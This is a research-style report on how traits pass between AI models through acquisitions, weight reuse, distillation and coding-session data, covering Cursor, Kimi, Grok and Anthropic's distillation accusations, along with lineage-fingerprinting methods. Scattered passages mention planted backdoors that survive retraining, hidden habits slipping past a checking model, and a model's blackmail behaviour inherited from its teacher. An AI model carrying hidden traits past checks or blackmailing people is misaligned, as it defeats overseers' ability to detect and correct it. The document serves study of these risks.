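Microsoft made a similar deal in March 2024, five months before Google's. It hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology. Tech Monitor puts the cost at $650 million. One of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI, a new unit whose products include the Copilot assistant, according to NBC Los Angeles.

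Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection amounted to a merger. It found that the deal fell under its merger rules but did not threaten competition, according to the CMA's summary of the decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft's Inflection AI Staff Hiring* quotes the CMA's reasoning that the team that develops a chatbot is at the core of the business. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA concluded that the staff, their know-how and the license together transferred Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots to Microsoft.

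The decision supports the idea that know-how moves with people, but it concerns their ability to build a chatbot, not the chatbot's personality. If users or reviewers thought Copilot had started to sound like Pi, that would be a reason to investigate. Measuring the change would require replies to the same prompts from Copilot before and after March 2024, from Pi, and from an unrelated assistant. Even a clear shift toward Pi could have a cause other than Microsoft's new hires, such as a new system prompt or OpenAI's training, since Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models at the time.

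## Cursor, Kimi and Grok: a company purchase that joined model lineages

Model lineages are easier to trace in SpaceX's purchase of Cursor than in the Character.AI and Inflection deals, because Cursor has described how it trained several of the models involved. Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and change software at a developer's request. Its users can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, or one of Cursor's own.

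### Composer 2 and its unnamed base model

On March 19, 2026, Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model from the weights of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer called Fynn found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's servers, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who looked into the model. By March 21, Cursor had confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other developers.

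Cursor's research team named Kimi in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which appeared later that month. The team also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, two other open Chinese models. It compared the candidates on their knowledge of programming libraries, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code, none of which measures a model's disposition.

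Cursor trained Kimi further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks resembling real Cursor sessions. Some rewards favored good coding style and communication, and others penalized the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Training also produced unwanted habits, such as putting long passages of reasoning into code comments, and Cursor added rewards to correct such problems. An odd habit in Composer 2 may therefore have come from Cursor's training rather than from Kimi.

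Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May, handyai, in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share at 85%. Cursor says Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, so it is a sibling of Composer 2 rather than a descendant. If the two figures count the same things, Cursor's training used about three times as much computing power as the Kimi base for Composer 2 (0.75 / 0.25) and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5 (0.85 / 0.15).

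We can't tell from these ratios how much of Kimi's behavior survived. In the backdoor experiments, the same amount of further training removed a planted behavior from one model but not from another.

### From partnership to purchase

SpaceX acquired the Grok models in February 2026, when it absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In April, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor with stock. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the deal had closed.

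Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8 and Grok 4.6 on August 12 under the April partnership, before the purchase. An auditor who looked for Cursor's influence only in models released after the purchase would miss these first two.

Staff at xAI and Cursor also trained models together before the sale. In May, xAI's top lawyer told employees to limit contact with Cursor's staff to what the partnership required, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026). They probably still shared know-how through the joint training, but the restriction makes it harder to guess how much they shared before August.

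### What went into Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 almost certainly did not start from Kimi's weights. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch. In a post collected by Backlist, Musk wrote that a new Grok foundation model, V9-Medium, had finished training and that its supplementary training had included a lot of Cursor data. V9-Medium has 1.5 trillion weights, compared with Kimi's 1.04 trillion. Neither statement names Grok 4.5, but the timing and the Cursor data are consistent with both being about it.

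Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* gives the best account of that data. Training included trillions of tokens recording how users worked with code, software tools and AI agents. Cursor says this taught the model how developers work and how agents interact with their surroundings.

Kimi may still have influenced Grok 4.5 indirectly. Reinforcement learning for a programming model needs practice environments, each with a problem, software to work on and a way to check the solution. Engineers specified these environments for Grok 4.5, and large groups of AI agents built and refined them. Cursor describes this as one way it used "the previous model" to speed up work on the next, and elsewhere in the announcement it calls Composer 2.5 its previous model. If Cursor meant Composer 2.5 in both places, a descendant of Kimi helped build the tasks that Grok 4.5 trained on. Such tasks can influence a model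 without containing examples of the behavior it learns, because they determine which solutions earn a reward.

Part of Composer 2.5's lineage is also undisclosed. Cursor trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 but did not say which model generated them, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Other companies' words in coding sessions

A recorded coding session can contain a lot of text from whichever model the developer chose. Suppose a developer asks Claude to fix a payment form. The record might include the request, Claude's explanation, the commands it ran and its edits to the code. If the developer accepts the edits, Claude's code becomes part of the project. If the developer asks a GPT model for another change the next day, the editor may include that code in the request.

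This makes it hard to remove one company's text from the data. A filter could delete every reply labeled as Claude's and still leave Claude's code in later sessions, where it looks like the programmer's own work. A model developer could also leave the agents' replies out of the training loss, as Tang and Yen did with divergence tokens. Some influence might remain even then, because people's requests and corrections depend on what the earlier model did.

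It isn't publicly known whether Grok 4.5 learned from other companies' outputs in this way. In its announcement, Cursor doesn't identify the agents in its data or mention filtering their text. If Cursor kept only sessions with Composer 2 and 2.5, the agents' text came from models descended from Kimi. If it also kept sessions with Claude or GPT models, Grok 4.5 may have learned from several companies' models without anyone intending it.

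Even a model with few users could account for a large amount of training data. In August 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of the editor's traffic. If that share also held for the training data, each trillion tokens would include about 50 billion from sessions with OpenAI's models. Much of that would be developers' own code, and the share was probably different when Cursor collected the data. But a small fraction of 50 billion tokens would still be far more text than the few thousand answers that changed students' attitudes to harm in Tang and Yen's experiment.

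### Cursor's own code in the training data

Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of the results for Grok 4.5. It explained in a footnote to the announcement that the training data had accidentally included an older copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage. It said the exact effect was unclear and that it had removed the code from the data for future models.

CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. In March, the company said this helped avoid contamination because the sessions are private, while other benchmarks use public code that models often train on. This protection failed once Cursor began supplying training data itself.

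handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, claims that the model had memorized the benchmark's answers, but the footnote doesn't establish this. The copied code may have contained finished solutions to some tasks, or it may only have made the model familiar with the files. Cursor could investigate by comparing Grok 4.5's lead over another model on tasks from Cursor's code with its lead on tasks from other projects. A lead that appeared only on Cursor's code would suggest that the accident caused it.

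### Grok 4.5 as the teacher of Grok 4.6

The link between the two Grok models is clearer. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that Grok 4.5 rewrote the worked examples used to fine-tune Grok 4.6, which is sequence distillation. The examples covered subjects including science, software and office work. Other models then checked them, and Cursor discarded the problematic ones. Grok 4.6 also trained on other model-written material about reasoning and technical concepts, but Cursor doesn't name the models that wrote it.

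Cursor reports that fine-tuning on these examples improved the model's behavior. It gives no figures and doesn't compare the model with one trained on another teacher's examples, so good examples from any source could have produced the improvement. It also doesn't say what the checks looked for. In the deletion experiment, a second model checked 1,200 plans and flagged only one as suspicious, yet the student still picked up its teacher's habit.

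Grok 4.6 probably started from the same base as Grok 4.5, because Cursor describes a longer supplementary training run for 4.6 and mentions a new base only for Grok 4.7. Hidden preferences pass most reliably between models that share a base. If Grok 4.5 had an unnoticed tendency, Grok 4.6 likely inherited it, although later reinforcement learning could have weakened or strengthened it.

Deleting the accidental copy of Cursor's code from later datasets also doesn't remove what Grok 4.5 learned from it, and Mansurov and colleagues found that small benchmark gains can pass between models through ordinary text. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Grok 4.6 scored 40.4% on a newer version of CursorBench, close to the 41.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show no sign of a large inherited advantage, but the old code may help with few of the new version's tasks.

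### The lineage as a graph

The table lists the links between these models. "Teacher text" means anything an earlier model wrote that a later one trained on.

| From | To | Type of link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 | Weights | Confirmed by Cursor |
| SpaceXAI's own base model | Grok 4.5 | Weights | Very likely |
| Cursor users' sessions | Grok 4.5 | User data | Confirmed by Cursor |
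| Composer 2.5 | Grok 4.5 | Teacher text, as practice environments | Likely |
| Claude, GPT and other models offered in Cursor | Grok 4.5 | Teacher text inside user data | Possible but unconfirmed |
| Cursor's researchers | Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | Staff | Confirmed joint training |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Teacher text | Confirmed by Cursor |
| Base of Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Weights | Likely |
| OpenAI's models | Earlier Grok models | Teacher text | Admitted by Musk under oath, according to OpenAI |

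The graph may extend further back, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

Composer uses Kimi's weights but Grok does not, so anything Grok 4.6 inherited from Kimi would have had to reach Grok 4.5 through sessions or practice environments, and then reach Grok 4.6 through Grok 4.5's examples. A narrow trait such as evasiveness about Chinese politics would probably be lost along the way, because coding work rarely involves the subject. A working habit, such as running a test after every edit, would have a better chance of being passed on because it appears in the recorded actions. The coding agent that learned from Claude's sessions shared a habit of this kind with Claude.

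### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

On August 28, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. Its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Cursor would keep access to existing OpenAI models until the cutoff but would not get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

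OpenAI gave two reasons for its distrust. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. For the second claim, OpenAI links to an April 30 Forbes report on Musk's admission that xAI distilled OpenAI data to train its models. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't identify the Grok models involved or say how much of their training this accounted for. The admission means Grok probably had an OpenAI ancestor before any Cursor data arrived, so a resemblance between Grok 4.5 and a GPT model could date from this earlier distillation rather than from Cursor's sessions.

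Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", while Truell said that Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the dispute. Truell added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

Anthropic had acted differently in June 2025, when it cut off the coding-tool company Windsurf's access to Claude after news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a purchase that later fell through. In both cases, a rival owned the customer or was about to, and the supplier could no longer be sure where its model's outputs would go. Competition alone might explain both decisions, so they don't show that any behavior had passed between models.

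The cutoff never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the November deadline arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build that week. The agreement adds the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and OpenAI says it strengthens protections on how others can use its models and their outputs. *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX said it was committed to supporting a variety of outside models.

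OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what the protections are. A ban on training with its outputs would block one way for future Grok models to inherit behavior from OpenAI's models, but it would not undo anything Grok 4.5 had already learned. The original cutoff would also have been incomplete, because developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly, and GPT-written code would still have appeared in their sessions.

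### The missing test of behavior

No public before-and-after test shows whether any disposition passed along these links. The closest evidence is a result on Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. handyai reports that Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for the previous Grok, but that its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. This rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 16% of all questions (0.65 × 0.25) to 26% (0.48 × 0.54).

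Grok 4.5 is more willing to guess, a change in disposition that may have come from training on coding sessions in which agents continue without asking. The new base model or the new reinforcement learning could also have caused it. Nobody has published results for a version trained without Cursor's data.

Cursor has tests that would be useful for studying inheritance. One measures how often a model edits code when the developer has only asked a question, and another measures how it handles an ambiguous request. The results section of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* covers coding ability and efficiency but gives no scores for these tests.

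Outsiders could run a similar test with models that are already available by asking each one questions about small software projects, without requesting changes, and counting how often it edited a file anyway. Kimi K2.5 is free to download, and Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are available through an online service. Composer 2.5 would be the hardest to include because it was available only inside Cursor at launch, according to Digital Applied (2026). Outsiders would also need a Grok model from before the partnership, if SpaceXAI still offers one.

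A comparison should give all the models the same tools and instructions. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, when Cursor ran it with Cursor's tools, but Moonshot reported 73.0%. This 7.9-point gap is almost as large as the 8.6 points by which Composer 2 beat Kimi in Cursor's setup. Tools could affect a model's habits as much as its scores.

The pattern of results would point to different routes:

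| Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2.5 | Earlier Grok | Grok 4.5 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often edits | Often edits | Rarely | Rarely | Composer kept the habit from Kimi's weights, and it did not reach Grok |
| Often edits | Often edits | Rarely | Often edits | Sessions or practice environments may have carried Kimi's habit to Grok |
| Rarely | Often edits | Rarely | Often edits | Cursor's data or methods taught the habit to both models |
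| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often edits | SpaceXAI's new training or another company's model is a better suspect |

Researchers would also need to test Claude and GPT models from the same months. If those models had also begun to edit more often, the change in Grok might reflect an industry trend or the text that Claude and GPT models wrote in Cursor's sessions, and this test could not distinguish between these explanations. It also could not separate the influence of Cursor's data from that of its staff, since both arrived with the partnership.

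Cursor and SpaceXAI could test the link between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 much more firmly by repeating Grok 4.6's fine-tuning with the same starting weights and prompts, but with examples written by an unrelated model. Any difference in how often the two versions of Grok 4.6 edited without permission would then come from the choice of teacher model. Engels and Nanda used this kind of swap to trace Gemini's blackmail behavior back to its teacher. The test would require repeating only the fine-tuning stage, which usually costs far less than training a base model.

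## Testing a finished model for its ancestry

Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi only after outsiders had found Kimi's name in data from Cursor's servers. Without such a clue, outsiders have only the finished model to examine. They may want to know whether two models are related, which one descends from the other, and whether a particular behavior passed between them. Evidence that two models are related often doesn't show which came from the other, and even proof of descent doesn't show that the behavior was inherited.

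### Two fingerprints of NVIDIA's Nemotron models

A fingerprint is a measurement of a finished model's weights or outputs that serves as evidence of its ancestry. Chang and colleagues tested two kinds of fingerprint on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which are a good test case because their release documents record whether each one started from the weights of a Qwen, Llama or NVIDIA model.

Cisco's tool fingerprints a model by its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble the original model's. The tool compares two models' weights in five ways and takes a weighted average of the results.

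VAIL fingerprints a model from its outputs on a fixed text, which is the same for every model. It records the raw scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities, then builds a table of numbers that approximates how the model turns its input into those scores. The fingerprint is a list of the sizes of the table's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the table stretches or shrinks its input in particular directions. For example, a table that doubled its input in one direction and halved it in another would have the fingerprint (2, 0.5). Two models with similar fingerprints get a similarity score close to 1.

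VAIL calls this a behavioral fingerprint, but the fingerprint doesn't measure dispositions. Tang and Yen's two teacher models had opposite attitudes to harm, but either tool would probably give nearly identical results for them because both were lightly retrained copies of the same model.

Chang and colleagues listed each Nemotron model's nearest neighbors, the models with the most similar fingerprints. They took the nearest 100 of the 1,159 models in VAIL's catalog and the nearest 15 of the 184 in Cisco's. They then calculated Qwen's share of those neighbors and averaged the shares within each group. The base rate is Qwen's share of the whole catalog, the share expected if neighbors were chosen at random.

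| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, by outputs | Range | Qwen share, by weights | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 0–54% | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% | 1–38% | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0–18% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Base rate | 14.9% | | 12.0% | |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, only one shuffle produced an equally strong ordering with VAIL's fingerprints, and none did with Cisco's. These results probably overstate the certainty, because many of the models are variants from the same series rather than independent cases. Meta's own models also had few Qwen neighbors (2.2% by VAIL's method), so the Llama-based Nemotrons resemble their ancestors in this respect.

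The researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, which make the two tools and would benefit if buyers began checking where models come from. They knew each model's documented origin beforehand, so the study tests whether fingerprints agree with known origins, which is easier than finding an unknown one. Cisco has published its toolkit, so others can try that method on models they choose.

### Why 1.89 times the base rate is not a probability

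Dividing 28.1 by 14.9 gives 1.89, so the Qwen-based Nemotrons had 89% more Qwen neighbors than chance would give them. That figure is not the probability that such a model descends from Qwen. NVIDIA's documents state that all 27 of these models started from Qwen's weights, so the probability is close to 100% for each of them. NVIDIA's own models had a ratio of 1.37, though none of them started from Qwen's weights. The ratio would also change if VAIL added hundreds of Qwen models to its catalog, even though the ancestry of the models being tested would stay the same.

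The probability that a model with a given test result descends from Qwen depends on three numbers: how often Qwen's descendants get that result, how often other models get it, and how common descendants are among the models being tested. As an invented example, suppose half of Qwen's descendants have at least 30 Qwen neighbors, compared with a tenth of other models. An examiner has 1,000 models, 200 of which descend from Qwen. Then 100 descendants and 80 other models have at least 30 neighbors, so a model with that result has a 100 in 180 chance of being a descendant, or about 56%. If only 20 of the 1,000 descend from Qwen, 10 descendants and 98 other models get the same result, and the chance falls to about 9%.

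Chang and colleagues report averages and ranges for groups, which don't give these numbers for a single model. The ranges also overlap heavily. By VAIL's method, at least one Qwen-based Nemotron had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbors, while one of NVIDIA's own models had 38. By Cisco's method, both groups ranged from one to five Qwen neighbors out of 15, so a Qwen-based model's count could also belong to one of NVIDIA's own.

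Shared data or teachers can also make models look related. A student that imitates a teacher's text may come to resemble it in its outputs without sharing any weights. NVIDIA used Qwen models to write some of its training data, which may be why VAIL's method places NVIDIA's own models closer to Qwen than expected by chance, while Cisco's method doesn't. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation but can't distinguish it from differences between the catalogs and methods, or from chance.

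A label such as "Qwen-based" can leave out part of the ancestry too. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had made that model by training Qwen's weights on text generated by its R1 model. The study counts AceReason-Nemotron-7B as Qwen-based, but it could also have inherited behavior from R1.

### Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies

A simpler test is to ask a model who made it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes replies that it is Claude when asked in English. People often take such answers as a sign that a developer trained its model on a competitor's outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this, but its evidence was different.

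In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic gives for the company's identity |
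|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless substitutes for politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its product plans |

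Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

All of this evidence comes from traffic to Claude rather than tests of the companies' models. If it is accurate, it shows a link and its direction, because Claude wrote the answers and the companies collected them. It doesn't show which answers the companies trained on or what their models learned from them. Judging by Tang and Yen's results, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have been enough to pass on a trait. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader could also have passed on some of Claude's preferences through scores alone.

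Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, but gives no measurements. The argument is plausible for refusals of dangerous requests, which would seldom appear in answers about coding. It's less convincing for general caution about hurting people, which was transferred through ordinary science answers in Tang and Yen's study.

Anthropic competes with the three companies, and it uses the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

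The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The dates limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable, but fine-tuning takes far less time than pretraining. They are also irrelevant to whether Moonshot used earlier Claude models.

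Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the White House's claim. China's Ministry of Commerce also said there was no evidence, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. NVIDIA's use of Qwen to write training data lends some support to the ministry's claim about American companies.

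In September, Anthropic made a different accusation, which affects anyone who tests a model through an online service. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also forwarded some requests. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours.

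If this is true, replies from the Kimi service that identify the model as Claude could occasionally be correct. A test of Kimi's style or attitudes through the service might also measure Claude's by mistake. If the developer has released a model's weights, examiners can avoid this problem by running the model themselves.

### Students that learn to call themselves Claude

A 2026 experiment tested whether training on another model's everyday answers can change what a student calls itself. The researchers took 1,000 ordinary questions from a public dataset and collected answers from several teachers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They removed any example that mentioned AI or named a model or company, then fine-tuned open models on the rest. They trained control students on human-written answers from the same dataset. They then asked each student 22 questions about its identity, repeating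 each question eight times.

The clearest results came from OLMo-3-32B, a base model with no training as an assistant. It called itself GPT in 25.6% of answers before fine-tuning, 45.5% after training on human answers and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. Training on GPT-4o's answers therefore raised the rate by 25 points more than training on human answers did. It called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after training on human answers and 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's, a difference of 50 points.

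This effect probably depends on the student's pretraining data, whereas the owl preference depends largely on shared starting weights. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot with a recognizable style also gives its name, and a model trained on enough of them can learn which name goes with which style. OLMo-3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. The older Pythia models, which were trained on little or no chatbot text, didn't show the effect.

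To check whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English, such as "Brazil have many cities". This removed nearly all of the effect for two of the three students they tested. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of its 66 points, so it seems to have also responded to the content of the answers.

The students were poor at identifying the exact teacher. They mostly named older, more famous models from the same family, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the teacher was Claude Sonnet 4. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on what OLMo called itself. Models already trained as assistants varied widely, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models hardly changed. The researchers trained each student only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

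Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misidentifies itself, sometimes saying it is DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, possibly because Chinese web text often associates chatbots with DeepSeek's name. A wrong name is therefore not enough to prove that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek or that Moonshot distilled Claude.

When a model gives the wrong name for itself, this shows only that it has learned to associate that name with the way it is speaking. It could have learned this from deliberate distillation, web text or both. A correct name is even weaker evidence, because a developer can train a model to give the right name whatever else it learned from. The identifier that exposed Composer 2 was better evidence because it didn't come from the language model's account of itself.

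A model that adopts another model's name hasn't necessarily inherited its other traits. One large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers after training on Claude's text, compared with 4.0% after training on human text. When asked 20 sensitive questions about China, the Claude-trained model still supported the Chinese government's position far more often than Claude did. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude avoided taking a side.

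### Putting a parent and child in order

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, tested a method for checking whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. The examiner needs the weights of the suspected parent, θ_P, the weights of the suspected child, θ_C, and the weights from which the parent itself started, θ₀. The method combines them into an artificial third model with the weights

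θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

The difference θ_P − θ_C represents what changed between parent and child. Adding it to the starting weights produces an artificial model that can answer questions. Suppose one weight started at 2, reached 5 in the parent and moved to 6 in the child. In the artificial model, that weight is 2 + 5 − 6 = 1. If the examiner had swapped the parent and child, it would be 2 + 6 − 5 = 3.

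The idea is that the parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning altered. To test language models, Shang and colleagues gave the parent, the child and the artificial model 300 prompts on subjects such as math and general knowledge, collected five answers to each prompt, and turned the answers into lists of numbers. A small network trained on model families with known histories then combined the child's list with the artificial model's. The closer the result was to the parent's list, the higher the score.

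Scores fell with each generation. In one set of image classifiers, they were typically 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, compared with 0.20 or less for unrelated models. An examiner can use this decline to put several possible ancestors in order.

The method also worked well on language models. It detected 97% of true relationships in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen2.5 family, and wrongly linked only 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. It could usually tell a direct parent from a more distant relative. In the Llama family, a true parent and child would score higher than a false pair about 98% of the time. The researchers used sibling models in place of grandparents in this test, so it's less clear how well the method would detect a swap of parent and child.

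A 2% error rate is low enough for checking one specific claim but too high for searching a large collection. An examiner who compared a model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would expect about 20 false matches. The language-model tests also covered few families, with five parent models for Llama and two for Qwen2.5.

Distillation weakens the method because the student doesn't inherit the parent's weights. Shang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by distilling a descendant into a smaller network of a different design. To examine the student, they first had to distill it back into a model with the parent's design. They detected 76% of the relationships when the student was fairly accurate and 36% when it was less accurate.

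The researchers expect a trusted authority to run the test after a court orders the accused developer to hand over its weights. Without a court order, outsiders can use the test only on models whose weights are public. For instance, they could check a claim that someone had fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, but they couldn't check whether Grok 4.6 shares a base with Grok 4.5.

### Tracing single sentences to a teacher

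In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for student models that learned from a teacher's text. They measured how probable each sentence in a student's answer was under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence's score under each model is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a score of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3), or 0.6.

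The method sorts sentences by comparing the three scores. The table uses invented scores and two thresholds from the study. Scores within 0.1 of each other count as nearly equal, and a difference of more than 0.15 between the teacher and the original student counts as large.

| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Teacher: the teacher was much likelier to write it |
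| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Student: the original student was much likelier to write it |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Shared: all three were about equally likely to write it |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 | Boosted: distillation made it likelier than it was for either model |

Liu and colleagues applied this method to three distilled models' answers to math and science questions. On average, more than 70% of sentences fell into the teacher or boosted categories. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyzes the question and plans what to do. In the two smaller models, they were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

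Boosted sentences are ones that the original student could already have written and that distillation made more frequent. Many involve checking earlier work or changing approach. A habit of this kind may become common after distillation even though the student didn't get it from the teacher, and a different teacher might have strengthened it just as much.

The method can also help identify an unknown teacher. Liu and colleagues took a student of DeepSeek-R1 and ran the analysis with R1 as the supposed teacher, then with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. With the wrong teacher, few sentences fell into the teacher category and relatively many into the student category. This is encouraging, but the test compared only two quite different models. If the true teacher isn't among the candidates, a close relative of it might appear to be the best match. The method also assumes which model taught the other.

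One test for ancestry compares the probability each model gives to every token of a text, but chat services rarely provide these probabilities. Anthropic could calculate Claude's probabilities for text written by Kimi K2.5, and anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and calculate its probabilities. The comparison also requires Kimi as it was before any training on Claude's text, and Moonshot may never have released that version.

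Averaging scores over a whole sentence could also hide the rare divergence tokens that carried much of the attitude to harm in Tang and Yen's experiment. An answer might therefore contain few teacher sentences even though the student had picked up the teacher's attitude.

### Whether a link carried the behavior

The methods answer different questions and need different access.

| Evidence | Is there a link? | Which way does it run? | Access needed |
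|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | Suggestive | Unknown | Weights, or raw output scores |
| The name a model gives itself | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Chat access |
| A supplier's traffic records | Strong evidence of collection, if accurate | From supplier to collector | The supplier's records |
| Shang and colleagues' method | Strong for fine-tuning, weaker for distillation | Can rank possible ancestors | Both models' weights and the parent's starting weights |
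| Liu and colleagues' method | Can favor one suspected teacher over another | Assumed in advance | Token probabilities from three models |

Release dates can sometimes help show which of two similar models descends from the other, because a model can't descend from one made after it. But both may also descend from a third model, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably do.

None of these methods can establish by itself that a model inherited a particular behavior from another. Ancestry shows how a trait could have reached a model but not whether it did, as Chang and colleagues also say of their own results. To find out, researchers have to measure the behavior and compare the model with one of a different origin.

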